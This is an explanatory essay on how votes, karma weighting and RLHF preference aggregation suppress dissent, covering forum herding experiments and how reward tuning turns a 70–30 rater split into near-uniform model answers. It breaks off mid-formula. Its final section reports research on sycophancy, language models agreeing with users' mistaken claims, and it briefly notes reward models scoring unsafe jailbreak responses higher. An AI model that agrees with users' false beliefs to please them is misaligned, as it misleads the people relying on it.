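The researchers see the results as encouraging for platforms that are considering a downvote button. Platforms have worried that negative feedback would drive people into echo chambers or make them angrier, and the study found no sign of either. People kept talking to the group that had just downvoted them, and did so more calmly. If they kept their positions, the calmer tone may even have helped their dissent, because readers are more likely to consider an objection that doesn't insult them. On this reading, downvotes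 encourage the polite disagreement most moderators hope for, without removing anyone's comment.

The findings also fit a less encouraging reading. The researchers' own explanation is that people are trying to maintain their reputation. A person who tones down an opinion to win back karma but believes it as firmly as before is complying under normative influence, even though they haven't switched sides. How strongly someone holds an opinion is part of what they believe, so a member who is convinced that helmet laws cause deaths but writes that they "may have some downsides" has given readers a false impression. If many members do this, readers may correctly judge how many people disagree but badly underestimate how strongly they disagree.

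People may have learned manners, if they mostly dropped insults from their comments, or learned to understate their views, if they mostly dropped conviction. An intensity rating doesn't separate the two, so both readings remain possible. The researchers asked whether a general move towards moderate opinion would itself be an echo chamber, and left the question for others. They also left open whether the results would hold for more emotional subjects such as politics and religion.

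In politics, wanting karma might not encourage moderation. Efstratiou compared members of four partisan subreddits who also took part in r/changemyview with similar members who did not. Those who took part used less hostile language but received 2.5% to 19% fewer upvotes per comment. The differences were small compared with the variation between individuals, and Efstratiou did not classify comments by whether they dissented. But if calm language gets fewer upvotes in these communities, a member who wants to recover lost karma there may gain more by sounding fierce and agreeing with everyone.

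### People who are missing from the data

Every study of reactions to votes includes only people who posted something. It misses those who kept quiet because they expected downvotes, a form of self-silencing that researchers try to measure with surveys. Those who posted may be unusually resilient, so their reactions are little evidence of how the others would have reacted.

Survey experiments can include people who would never post. The Society Pages describes one in which Chen and Han asked participants to imagine giving their opinion of COVID-19 social distancing anonymously on a public forum. In some scenarios, they might receive dislikes. Comparing the answers can show whether expected disapproval discourages people from giving their opinion, although an imagined dislike may hurt less than a real one.

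Researchers could test for conformity more directly among people who do post. They could collect comments on a single topic from before and after a downvote, and ask judges who don't know the order to rate position, confidence and rudeness separately. They could also ask the authors in private what they believe, to tell compliance from acceptance. Even then, the replies rather than the votes might have persuaded those who changed their minds.

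## How visible scores steer later votes and attention

Voting can make dissent less visible on a forum even when every dissenter posts and nobody softens their view. Readers usually see a comment's score before they vote, and the score affects how prominently the forum displays the comment. A few early votes can therefore change how later readers judge the comment and how many of them see it.

A comment's early score can affect its later score through herding, in which later voters follow earlier votes instead of judging independently. It can also affect how many people see the comment. If a low score pushes a helmet sceptic's comment to the bottom of a thread on a cycling forum, few people will vote on it, and the score will stay low even if each of them makes up their own mind. Ordinary voting records can't separate either effect from quality, because a comment with good early votes may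 just be a good comment. Researchers have therefore added random votes to comments on real forums and compared them with comments they left alone.

### False votes on a news site

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) report the best-known experiment of this kind, which they ran on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. It lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The researchers gave some new comments a false upvote and others a false downvote, and left a control group alone.

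The first person to view a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of a control comment. For example, if 50 of every 1,000 first viewers would upvote a control comment, 66 would upvote one with a false upvote. The advantage grew as more people voted, and final ratings were 25% higher on average. Voters did not offset this by downvoting these comments more than control comments, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the LessWrong post *Meta: social influence bias and the karma system*.

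False downvotes, by contrast, drew further downvotes from some people but extra upvotes from others, who seemed to be correcting a vote they thought unfair. According to Taylor (2013), in the *Science* paper on social influence bias, the two reactions cancelled out in the long run, leaving the average final rating about where it would have been without the false downvote.

The site did not sort comments by popularity, so a false upvote could not raise a comment's rating just by moving it up the page. Taylor reports little evidence that it attracted a different kind of voter, such as people who upvote nearly everything. More people voted on the manipulated comments, but the share of upvotes also changed within groups of similar users, which suggests that they judged the comments differently. Where votes are anonymous, nobody can win approval by casting one, so the more natural explanation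 is informational influence, in which people take a good score as a sign that a comment is good.

Upvotes led to herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not detectably in economics, IT, fun or general news. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. The difference matters for dissent because a forum's members are most likely to have a shared opinion to defend on politics and culture.

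People may not notice that scores influence them. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) cites a survey in which Reddit users said social influence had little effect on how they voted.

### False votes on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, at random. Four days later it recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. Across 93,019 posts, a random upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and a random downvote lowered it by 5.2%. Posts with the extra upvote were also 24.6% more likely than the control group to reach a score of at least 2,000.

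These averages mostly reflect a small number of very popular posts. At least half of all posts finished with a score of 2 or less, whatever the program did, so an early vote usually made no difference. It mattered for the few posts that had a chance of reaching a large audience.

A parallel experiment on comments had a more lopsided result. A downvote reduced the average score by 37.4%, but an upvote had no significant effect on it. Votes on comments also had little effect unless they came early, and an upvote cast an hour after the comment was posted had no detectable effect.

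The 37.4% figure is less reliable than the results for posts. The program was equally likely to choose each of the three treatments, and the three groups of posts were nearly equal in size. But the comment groups in the analysis contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments, and chance would almost never produce gaps that large. The paper also gives the total number of comments as 128,316 in one place and 96,486 in another. Some comments probably dropped out of the data, more from some groups than from others, which could bias the comparison.

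### Why downvotes did more damage on Reddit

Ranking is the most likely reason that downvotes did lasting harm on Reddit but not on the news site. A downvoted comment on the news site kept its place on the page, so people who thought the vote unfair could find the comment and correct the vote. On Reddit, a downvote makes a comment less visible, so fewer people see it and can correct the vote. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, and Glenski and Weninger suggest that in a busy thread, one downvote could push a new comment out of view. They could not check this because they had not recorded each comment's position.

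Friendship may also have helped on the news site, where members could mark one another as friends. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, told MIT News that friends tended to counteract the negative votes. Reddit has few such ties. Glenski and Weninger looked for pairs of users who often replied to each other and found that more than 99.9% of comments answered someone the commenter had never replied to before.

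Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the rise in post scores to visibility. If they are right, their experiment is weaker evidence of herding than it seems, because posts seen by more readers would have received more upvotes even if each reader had judged independently. They also describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg, who showed people the same items in different orders. When popular items came first, small early differences in votes led to very different final results. A random order gave the least biased ratings but showed people more dull material.

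Neither experiment classified comments by whether they dissented. The false votes went to jokes, questions and recipes as well as arguments, so the results show the effect of one arbitrary vote on an average comment. Dissenting comments might do worse, for several reasons. On a forum where two thirds of voters reject a view and vote accordingly, the first vote on a comment defending it will be a downvote two times out of three. Such a comment also has fewer sympathetic readers to correct its score. And because ranking is relative, herding can push it down without any downvotes by raising comments that agree with the majority. But some of the people who corrected false downvotes may have cared more about fairness than agreement, and they might do the same for a well-argued comment they disagree with.

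### What earns a high score

Herding and ranking amplify whatever early voters reward. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied which kinds of writing earn upvotes, using 11 million Reddit posts from 100 subreddits in 2020. They compared posts in the top quarter of scores for their subreddit and month with lower-scoring posts from the same subreddit on the same day. They also accounted for each author's activity, scores on earlier posts and account age.

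Posts that invited a broad discussion had 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help, and more readable posts had 40% higher odds. Each figure is for a difference of one standard deviation, roughly the typical difference between a post and the average. Odds can make effects sound larger than they are. If 25% of posts get a high score, 43% higher odds raises that share to 32%. Posts with many questions had about 30% lower odds and toxic posts about 5% lower. Tentative language also reduced a post's chances, and accounts less than 90 days old had a disadvantage of about 6%.

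The result on hedging suggests that toning down an unpopular opinion to recover karma could make it score worse, though the hedging itself may not be the cause. Goyal and colleagues note that their causal claims assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the wording and the score, and they did not measure whether readers agreed with a post. People probably hedge more when they expect disagreement, so hedged posts could score badly because more of them express unpopular views.

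Communities also differ in what they reward. Efstratiou cites research finding that the 1,000 most upvoted comments of 2017 on r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump subreddit that Reddit later banned, contained much more extreme and hateful speech than comments with fewer upvotes. The average penalty for toxicity across 100 subreddits evidently did not apply there. Efstratiou also cites interviews with moderators of r/AskHistorians, who said visitors tend to upvote attractive answers that fit their biases over more accurate ones.

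The upvote shortfall that Efstratiou found for partisans who took part in r/changemyview also varied by home community. These partisans received about 19% fewer upvotes than similar members who did not take part on r/SandersForPresident, 14% fewer on r/The_Donald and 8% fewer on the far-left r/ChapoTrapHouse. The 2.5% shortfall on r/Conservative was not clearly different from zero.

Typical members of the two groups scored about the same. The difference was mostly at the top, where the highest-scoring comments came from people who had not taken part in r/changemyview. Ranking shows those comments to the most readers, so a small average penalty can accompany a large difference in influence. This is not a measured penalty for dissent, however, because someone who enjoys debate elsewhere may agree entirely with their home community.

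### Commenters who know the majority's verdict

Votes and comments can move in different directions. Researchers can compare them on the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole because it announces what the majority thinks at a fixed time. Members describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters answer with one of four judgments: the poster was in the wrong, the poster was not, everyone was, or nobody was. After 18 hours, the subreddit adds up the upvotes for each judgment and displays the winner beside the post's title.

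*Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) compared comments from before and after the verdict became public, using about four million comments in 4,695 threads. Conformity should have made judgments converge on the verdict, but on average they did not, and disagreement within threads stayed about the same. Goglia and colleagues interpret their results as anti-conformity, a tendency to move away from the majority.

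When the verdict concerned only the author, new commenters after the 18-hour mark gave the majority's judgment somewhat more often than people had just before it, which is a sign of conformity. They gave it less often when the verdict concerned everyone in the story. These shifts were small. The clearest change, whatever the verdict, was a rise in comments with no judgment.

The forum's rules suggest a simpler reason for this than self-silencing. Judgments posted after 18 hours don't count towards the verdict, so late commenters have less reason to give one. The signs of anti-conformity may also come from who chooses to comment. Only about 1% of users came back to give a new judgment after the verdict, so the before-and-after comparison is between different people. Readers who think a settled verdict is wrong have more reason to comment than those who agree with it, so comments could diverge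 from the majority even if nobody changed their mind.

Early commenters were also subject to influence, since they could read the comments above theirs. The study therefore measures how much influence an official announcement adds. The forum also makes disagreement relatively easy, because its rules forbid downvoting comments for disagreeing and a commenter who misjudges a stranger's family quarrel has not betrayed a shared cause.

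Still, this study comes closest of these to measuring dissent directly, because it records whether each judgment matched the majority's. People who disagreed with a known majority kept saying so. They also seem to have tried to persuade others, because their comments were more likely than agreeing ones to appeal to shared interests or motives, and no more likely to express conflict, according to a language classifier.

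### Votes that count for more

Each Reddit member's vote counts equally, at least in principle. Votes from members with more karma count for more on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, where people in the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good. LessWrong's *Vote Strength* and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* give the same scale. An ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from a member with at least 1,000 karma. Members can also hold down the button to cast a strong vote, which is worth 1 point from someone with no karma, 3 points at 100 karma, 6 at 1,000, 9 at 10,000 and 16 at 500,000.

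Suppose somebody posts a criticism of a view that most established members hold. Eight newcomers with fewer than 10 karma each give it an ordinary upvote, and two members with 10,000 karma each give it a strong downvote. Leaving out the author's own vote, the score is:

8 × 1 − 2 × 9 = −10

If every vote counted equally, the score would be +6. A reader who looks only at the −10 would conclude that most voters disliked the post, although 80% liked it. Most of the reversal comes from the strong votes. If the two established members had cast ordinary downvotes, worth 2 points each, the score would have been +4. Members who often use strong votes therefore have more influence than equally senior members who rarely do.

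Critics say this encourages groupthink. People who express the forum's dominant views earn karma, the karma strengthens their votes, and they use those votes to reward others who share their views. Dissenting posts rank lower, some dissenters stop participating, and the remaining voters agree even more. Members who want their side to prevail also have a reason to vote against their opponents' posts on unrelated topics, because losing karma weakens the opponents' votes.

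The scale limits this feedback, because each extra point of voting strength requires more karma than the last. Doubling one's karma from 5,000 to 10,000 raises a strong vote only from 8 points to 9 and leaves an ordinary vote unchanged. In *eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one member was shocked that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders. Another pointed out that nobody there had 25,000 karma, so the largest strong vote in practice was worth 9. That is still a large advantage on a comment with few votes.

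The main defence of giving stronger votes to people with more karma is that karma tracks judgment. In *Poll: Should people with more forum karma have more powerful votes?* (2025), Toby Tremlett argued that karma is an imperfect but useful measure of a writer's contribution, and that people with high karma tend to recognise good posts. Tremlett usually agreed when a post's score fell below zero, and rarely saw members use strong downvotes to suppress good material. Other defenders say weighting protects a forum when a controversy brings in many outsiders, who can outvote the regular members on Reddit. They also say that well-argued criticism still scores well.

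The claim that weighting rewards judgment is hard to test without assuming the answer. If members give karma partly for agreement, then people with a lot of karma will be good at predicting what the forum likes, and their votes will look like good taste to anyone who shares its outlook. The same doubt applies to Tremlett's observation about posts below zero. A measure of quality that does not come from the forum's votes would help, such as ratings by knowledgeable outsiders who have not seen the scores. If weighting rewards judgment, weighted scores should match those ratings better than equal votes do, both for posts that challenge the consensus and for posts that support it.

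Both sides could be partly right. Experienced members may be better than newcomers at spotting a factual error or a bad argument, but also more attached to the forum's established opinions. If so, giving their votes extra weight would improve the ranking of most posts but worsen it for the minority that challenge those opinions. An overall improvement in quality would therefore not show that dissenting posts are judged fairly.

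## What a reward model keeps of raters who disagree

When a forum ranks an unpopular comment last, readers can still scroll down to it. A chatbot usually gives each user a single answer, so most users may never see an opinion that training has made rare. How rare it becomes depends on what the reward model records about raters who disagree and how strongly the developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards.

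### Three views a model could follow

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that helmet laws for cyclists do more harm than good, pastes in a forum thread in which every comment calls for compulsory helmets for everyone, and asks whether their city should pass a law. Most raters would prefer an answer that recommends a law for children only, whoever was asking. If the model advises against any law, it has gone along with the user; if it recommends a law for everyone, it has gone along with the majority in the prompt; and if it recommends a law for children only, it has given the answer most raters prefer.

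Often the user, the thread and the raters all agree, so the answer doesn't show which of them the model followed. When they conflict, agreeing with one means disagreeing with another. Shapira and colleagues use the example of a user who writes that climate change is a hoax. A sycophantic model agrees. A model that follows raters who accept climate science corrects the user, which may look like independence but could be conformity to the raters. Counting how often a model contradicts its users therefore measures sycophancy, not conformity in general.

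The influences also work at different times. The user's opinion and the pasted thread are part of the text the model processes when it answers. The raters' opinions changed the model itself earlier, during training, and do not appear in the conversation.

### How a 70–30 split becomes 98.6%

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a neutral question, and 70 prefer A while 30 prefer B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in reward that best fits these choices is the natural logarithm of the odds:

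rA − rB = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Tuning then multiplies the model's odds of giving A rather than B by e^(0.85β), which is the same as raising 7/3 to the power β. If the model started out giving the two answers equally often, it ends up as follows:

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Gives A | Gives B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

With β at 5, an answer that three raters in ten preferred turns up about once in 70 replies. Nobody pressured the raters. The 30 who preferred B said so, and their votes affected the reward model, since the gap would have been much larger than 0.85 if nearly everyone had chosen A. Their view mostly disappears in the tuning step, which trains the model to get a high reward and so pushes it to give the higher-scoring answer nearly every time.

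Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, even a 51–49 split among raters would produce a model that always gives the majority's answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this extreme case preference collapse in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The penalty keeps close splits fairly close, so at β = 5, 51–49 becomes only 55–45.

But the penalty also biases the tuned model towards whatever the starting model tended to do. At β = 1, the tuned model reproduces the raters' 70–30 split only if it started out giving A half the time. If it started out giving A 79% of the time, it ends at 90%. If it started out at 10%, it ends at only 21%, although most raters prefer A. If the starting model never gives an answer, the tuned model never will either, however much raters would have liked it. Xiao and colleagues stress that this bias occurs even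 when the reward model represents the raters perfectly, so better data on raters wouldn't remove it.

Xiao and colleagues also looked for the problem in two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. They generated two responses to each prompt and compared how likely the starting model was to produce each. Very often one response had nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since every extra word makes a text less probable, so a short response is usually more probable than a long one. That makes the experiment weak evidence about opinions. The same opinion can also be worded in countless ways, so a model might strongly favour one text over another and still produce arguments for each side about equally often.

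### Pooling raters who want different things

Different groups of raters can produce the same 70–30 split. In one group, 70 people firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B. In another, all 100 find the choice difficult, and each would pick A 70% of the time. The reward model receives the same data in both cases, although only the first group contains a minority that prefers B.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's values, carelessness and the instructions the rater was following. Raters often disagree for one reason or another. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two training projects that used trained raters.

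Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when a developer pools such raters, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This old voting rule gives an option credit for every rival it beats on every ballot. Here, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. The rule agrees with the majority when there are only two answers, but it may not when there are three or more. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red has the highest Borda count, even though a majority prefers blue.

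- Red beats green on 5 ballots and blue on 2, which makes 7.
- Blue beats red on 3 ballots and green on 3, which makes 6.
- Green beats blue on 2 ballots and red on none, which makes 2.

Red wins, even though three of the five people rank blue first and blue would therefore beat either rival in a head-to-head vote. If we fit the Bradley–Terry formula to these ballots and use it to tune an evenly balanced model at β = 5, the model answers "red" about 82% of the time and "blue", the majority's first choice, only about 18%.

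Green causes this, although nobody ranks it first. Everyone places it directly below red, as if it were a slightly worse version of red, which gives red an extra win in every ranking. Without green, blue would beat red by three to two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to near-copies among the known faults of Borda counting, along with a tendency to favor an option that most people find acceptable over one that a majority strongly wants. For a language model, sensitivity to near-copies means that the winner depends on which answers the raters happened to see. If the starting model often writes weak versions of one opinion, the best version of that opinion gains an advantage.

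Raters who understood the rule could also exploit it. If the three who like blue had claimed to like red least, red's total would have dropped to 4 and blue would have won. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. This would be a kind of preference falsification, but unlike a conformist, the rater would be lying to make their own view prevail.

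It isn't clear how often real training departs from majority rule in this way. The theorem assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a later result that RLHF agrees with the majority on every pair of answers if a single person judges each comparison. Developers usually collect only a few judgments per comparison, so the single-judge assumption may be closer to practice.

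Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Suppose that reading about it costs 80 of 100 students 1 point of benefit each and gives the other 20 students 10 points each. Mentioning the grant does 120 points more good than harm, but students would vote against it 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they don't conclude that strong preferences should always count for more.

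They also measured the effect of pooling in a real dataset, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two responses and others the more harmless. They tested reward models on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the unsafe response higher on 3.7% of these prompts. Adding the helpfulness judgments raised this to 25.1%. The two groups of raters had different instructions rather than different opinions, but a reward model would pool differences of opinion in the same way.

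Reward models also seem to predict people's ratings less well when people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of six leading reward models with people's average ratings of 750 responses to open-ended requests, each rated by 25 people. The scores matched the averages less closely for the responses that divided people most. Part of that drop is probably statistical. A response that gets every rating from 1 to 5 has an average near the middle, so the averages of divisive responses differ little from one another, and even a good reward model would rank them less accurately.

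### Sameness in what models write

Raters can narrow a model's output without having any view on the subject. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes research by Zhang and colleagues on typicality bias, a preference for familiar-sounding text. Raters tended to favour responses that were already likely under an untuned model, even when the alternatives were equally correct. This reinforces the starting model's existing tendencies. If, for illustration, a text's reward were the logarithm of its starting probability, two equally good phrasings that began at 60% and 40% would end up at 88% and 12% with β at 4.

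Some evidence suggests that the narrowing happens during preference training in particular. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which models kept their variety while they learned to imitate example answers, and lost it when they were tuned on preferences. After that tuning, all of a model's answers meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about matters on which many people hold misconceptions. Giving one consistent answer to such a question is an improvement if the answer is true. Narrowing is also not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models write more varied text than the human writing they are meant to match.

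Jiang and colleagues also provide the best-known evidence of sameness. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each request from each one. A program scored the similarity of every pair of responses, with 1 for identical meaning. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group wrote that it is a weaver.

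Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and concluded that the results don't establish the effect. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores only with those for responses to unrelated requests (0.1 to 0.2). Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, so some excess similarity remains, but it is much smaller than it first appeared.

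The river is still the dominant metaphor for time. It appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of the original researchers' responses that Schaeffer and colleagues could check. The rest used various rarer images, with the weaver in only 3.3% of the original responses. Neither team has a human comparison, so nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied. Many people might choose the river too, since it is among the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

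A model that always compares time to a river has lost variety but not dissent, because comparing time to a thief instead would not express a different opinion. Conversely, a model could write 50 essays in favour of helmet laws, each with different arguments and examples, and a similarity score would count them as varied although none of them dissents. The same score would probably rate "Helmet laws do more good than harm" and "helmet laws do more harm than good" as highly similar because they use the same words. To find out whether models have lost dissent, researchers have to classify the positions that the answers take.

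### Whose opinions the answers express

Opinion surveys make that possible, because each answer option is a position and the share of people who chose it is known. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the options with how the American public, and 60 groups within it, had answered. On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

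Models tuned on human feedback moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people and became more one-sided. One of them, text-davinci-003, assigned more than 99% of its probability to approval of Joe Biden, as if the dominant view in certain groups were the only one.

This one-sidedness explains why OpenAI's text-davinci-003 matched even liberals less closely than the untuned davinci model did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.72 for liberals and from 0.77 to 0.66 for very conservative people. A model can lean towards liberals and still match them badly, because liberals disagree with one another and the model's answers hardly vary. The two models may differ in more than feedback tuning, so tuning may not account for the whole change.

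A newer study, *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), compares models more carefully, using three pairs in which one model is the tuned version of the other. The researchers put 59 Pew questions about the economy to the models in two ways. In the first, the model answered in its own words as if it were a single survey participant, and the researchers tallied its answers over many runs. In the second, they asked the model directly what percentage of people would choose each option.

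The untuned models were better at playing participants, in all three pairs and for every group tested, but the tuned models were generally better at stating the percentages. For the largest pair, two versions of Olmo with 32 billion parameters, tuning raised the error in playing participants from 0.44 to 0.64 and lowered the error in stating percentages from 0.46 to 0.35. Assuming that every option is equally popular gives an error of 0.58, which is lower than the tuned model's error in playing participants. Tuned models also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their real size, while untuned models shrank them to about 70%.

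Tuning therefore doesn't seem to erase what a model has learned about minority opinions. The tuned model can report that 30% of people in a group hold a view, but when it plays members of that group, it expresses the view much less than 30% of the time. The finding may not apply to the most advanced models, which can't be checked because their developers don't release untuned versions for comparison. Grief-Albert and colleagues also leave open which stage of tuning causes the gap.

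A model can lose minority answers even when no rater objected to them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which a model should pick every option equally often. Tuned models gave the same option more than 94% of the time, though raters have no reason to disapprove of the others in such a task.

It is harder to tell whether the surviving opinions are the raters' own. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on survey questions and found that they best matched people from the American South with little formal education, nearly the opposite of the educated liberals in the study by Santurkar and colleagues. The reward models ranked the groups in a similar order (average correlation 0.67), so the result isn't a quirk of one model. But it could be partly a product of the method. A reward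 model that gives similar scores to all the options will best match whichever group has the most evenly spread answers, whatever that group believes.

The leftward lean has lasted in most chatbots. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through political role-play and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, which was not clearly different from neutral. Raters may have caused the lean, but so may the training text or the developers' decisions.

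A model can also lean toward one side and still include dissent in its answers. Many tuned models respond to political questions by setting out several positions. If the answer that 70% of raters prefer is "most studies find that helmets prevent head injuries, but critics argue that compulsory laws discourage cycling", then a model that gives it 98.6% of the time shows nearly every user the dissenting argument. The survey studies can miss this when they require the model to choose one option.

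The balance can be superficial in another sense. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes an experiment that shifted a model's internal activity in a partisan direction while it wrote. The untuned version produced partisan text. The tuned version's internal activity shifted just as much, but its text stayed balanced. A model needs some internal representation of partisan positions to describe them fairly, so finding one is not evidence of a hidden opinion, even though the result resembles compliance.

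### When the majority should prevail

For many questions, a developer should want to turn 70% into 98.6%. If 70 of 100 pharmacists choose the correct dose of a drug and 30 make a mistake, a model that reproduced their split would give the wrong dose to three users in ten.

A mathematical result that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century philosopher, gives a general reason to trust majorities. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A model that always follows the majority would then be far more accurate than one that copies a randomly chosen rater. But if each person has only a 40% chance of being right, for instance because of a widespread misconception, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. And if the raters all learned the same mistake from the same source,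 adding more of them doesn't help.

Raters can therefore reach a consensus without being well informed. Raters who are good at judging clear writing may know little about tax law, and their majority view on a tax question may be worth less than the opinion of one accountant who disagrees. The case for following the majority is strongest when the question has a correct answer and the raters can recognise it.

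Majority opinion is weakest as evidence on questions of value. People who disagree about whether a city should restrict personal freedom to prevent injuries may agree on all the facts, and then a larger majority isn't evidence that its side is right. Even so, Santurkar and colleagues note that an exact match with the public may not be desirable, and that matching certain groups more closely could mean matching racist views. But a developer who wants the model to be firm about drug doses and open about helmet laws can't get this from the size of the majority, because a 70–30 split produces the same gap in reward in both cases.

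## Agreement with the user

Raters who disagree about helmet laws may still all prefer answers that agree with the user. If the reward model learns this preference, tuning can make the language model sycophantic even when the raters are evenly split on the laws.

### What raters reward

The best-known evidence that raters have this preference comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which paid raters had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 qualities, such as truthfulness, empathy, assertiveness and how well they matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each quality affected the raters' choice when the others were equal.

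Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of the raters' choice, though not always the best. Even the strongest single quality changed an answer's chance of winning by only about 6 percentage points, which turns an even choice into a 56–44 split. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that split is a reward gap of 0.24. With β at 5, that gap would lead an evenly balanced model to choose the favored answer 77% of the time. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so when a user was wrong, the two preferences conflicted.

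Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user with answers that corrected the user, to see which were preferred. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Paid raters also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to somebody else's mistake and could not look anything up, so some of the apparent preference for agreement may come from difficulty telling which answer is true.

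Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. Best-of-N selection, with up to 32 candidate answers, made it less likely to repeat such mistakes or to accept a wrong answer the user had suggested. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

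*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a stricter definition of inappropriate agreement, counting it only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. The researchers calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from competing models. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

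The agreement that raters favoured was often justified. When users made valid factual claims, raters preferred the more agreeable answer by about 14 points in both the Anthropic dataset and Chatbot Arena. The datasets differed most when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. In those cases, raters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in the Anthropic data, but preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

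Unlike the 2023 estimates, these margins don't control for other qualities, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was clearer or more complete. Still, they make it hard to argue that people simply like being agreed with. The preference for agreement seems to be modest on average and to depend heavily on the rater and on what the user has claimed.

### When optimisation increases agreement

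Shapira and colleagues worked out what determines whether a modest preference has a large effect after tuning or none. In one of their test prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that they think it can (it can't). Suppose the starting model agrees with this user in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in the other 80%.

Tuning multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, e^(βr), and then rescales. The central theorem is that the change in the rate of agreement equals the covariance between agreement and weight, divided by the average weight. Covariance measures whether two things tend to go together. Here it is positive if the starting model's agreeing answers have higher weights on average than its correcting ones. When every answer either agrees or corrects, the theorem becomes:

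change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / m

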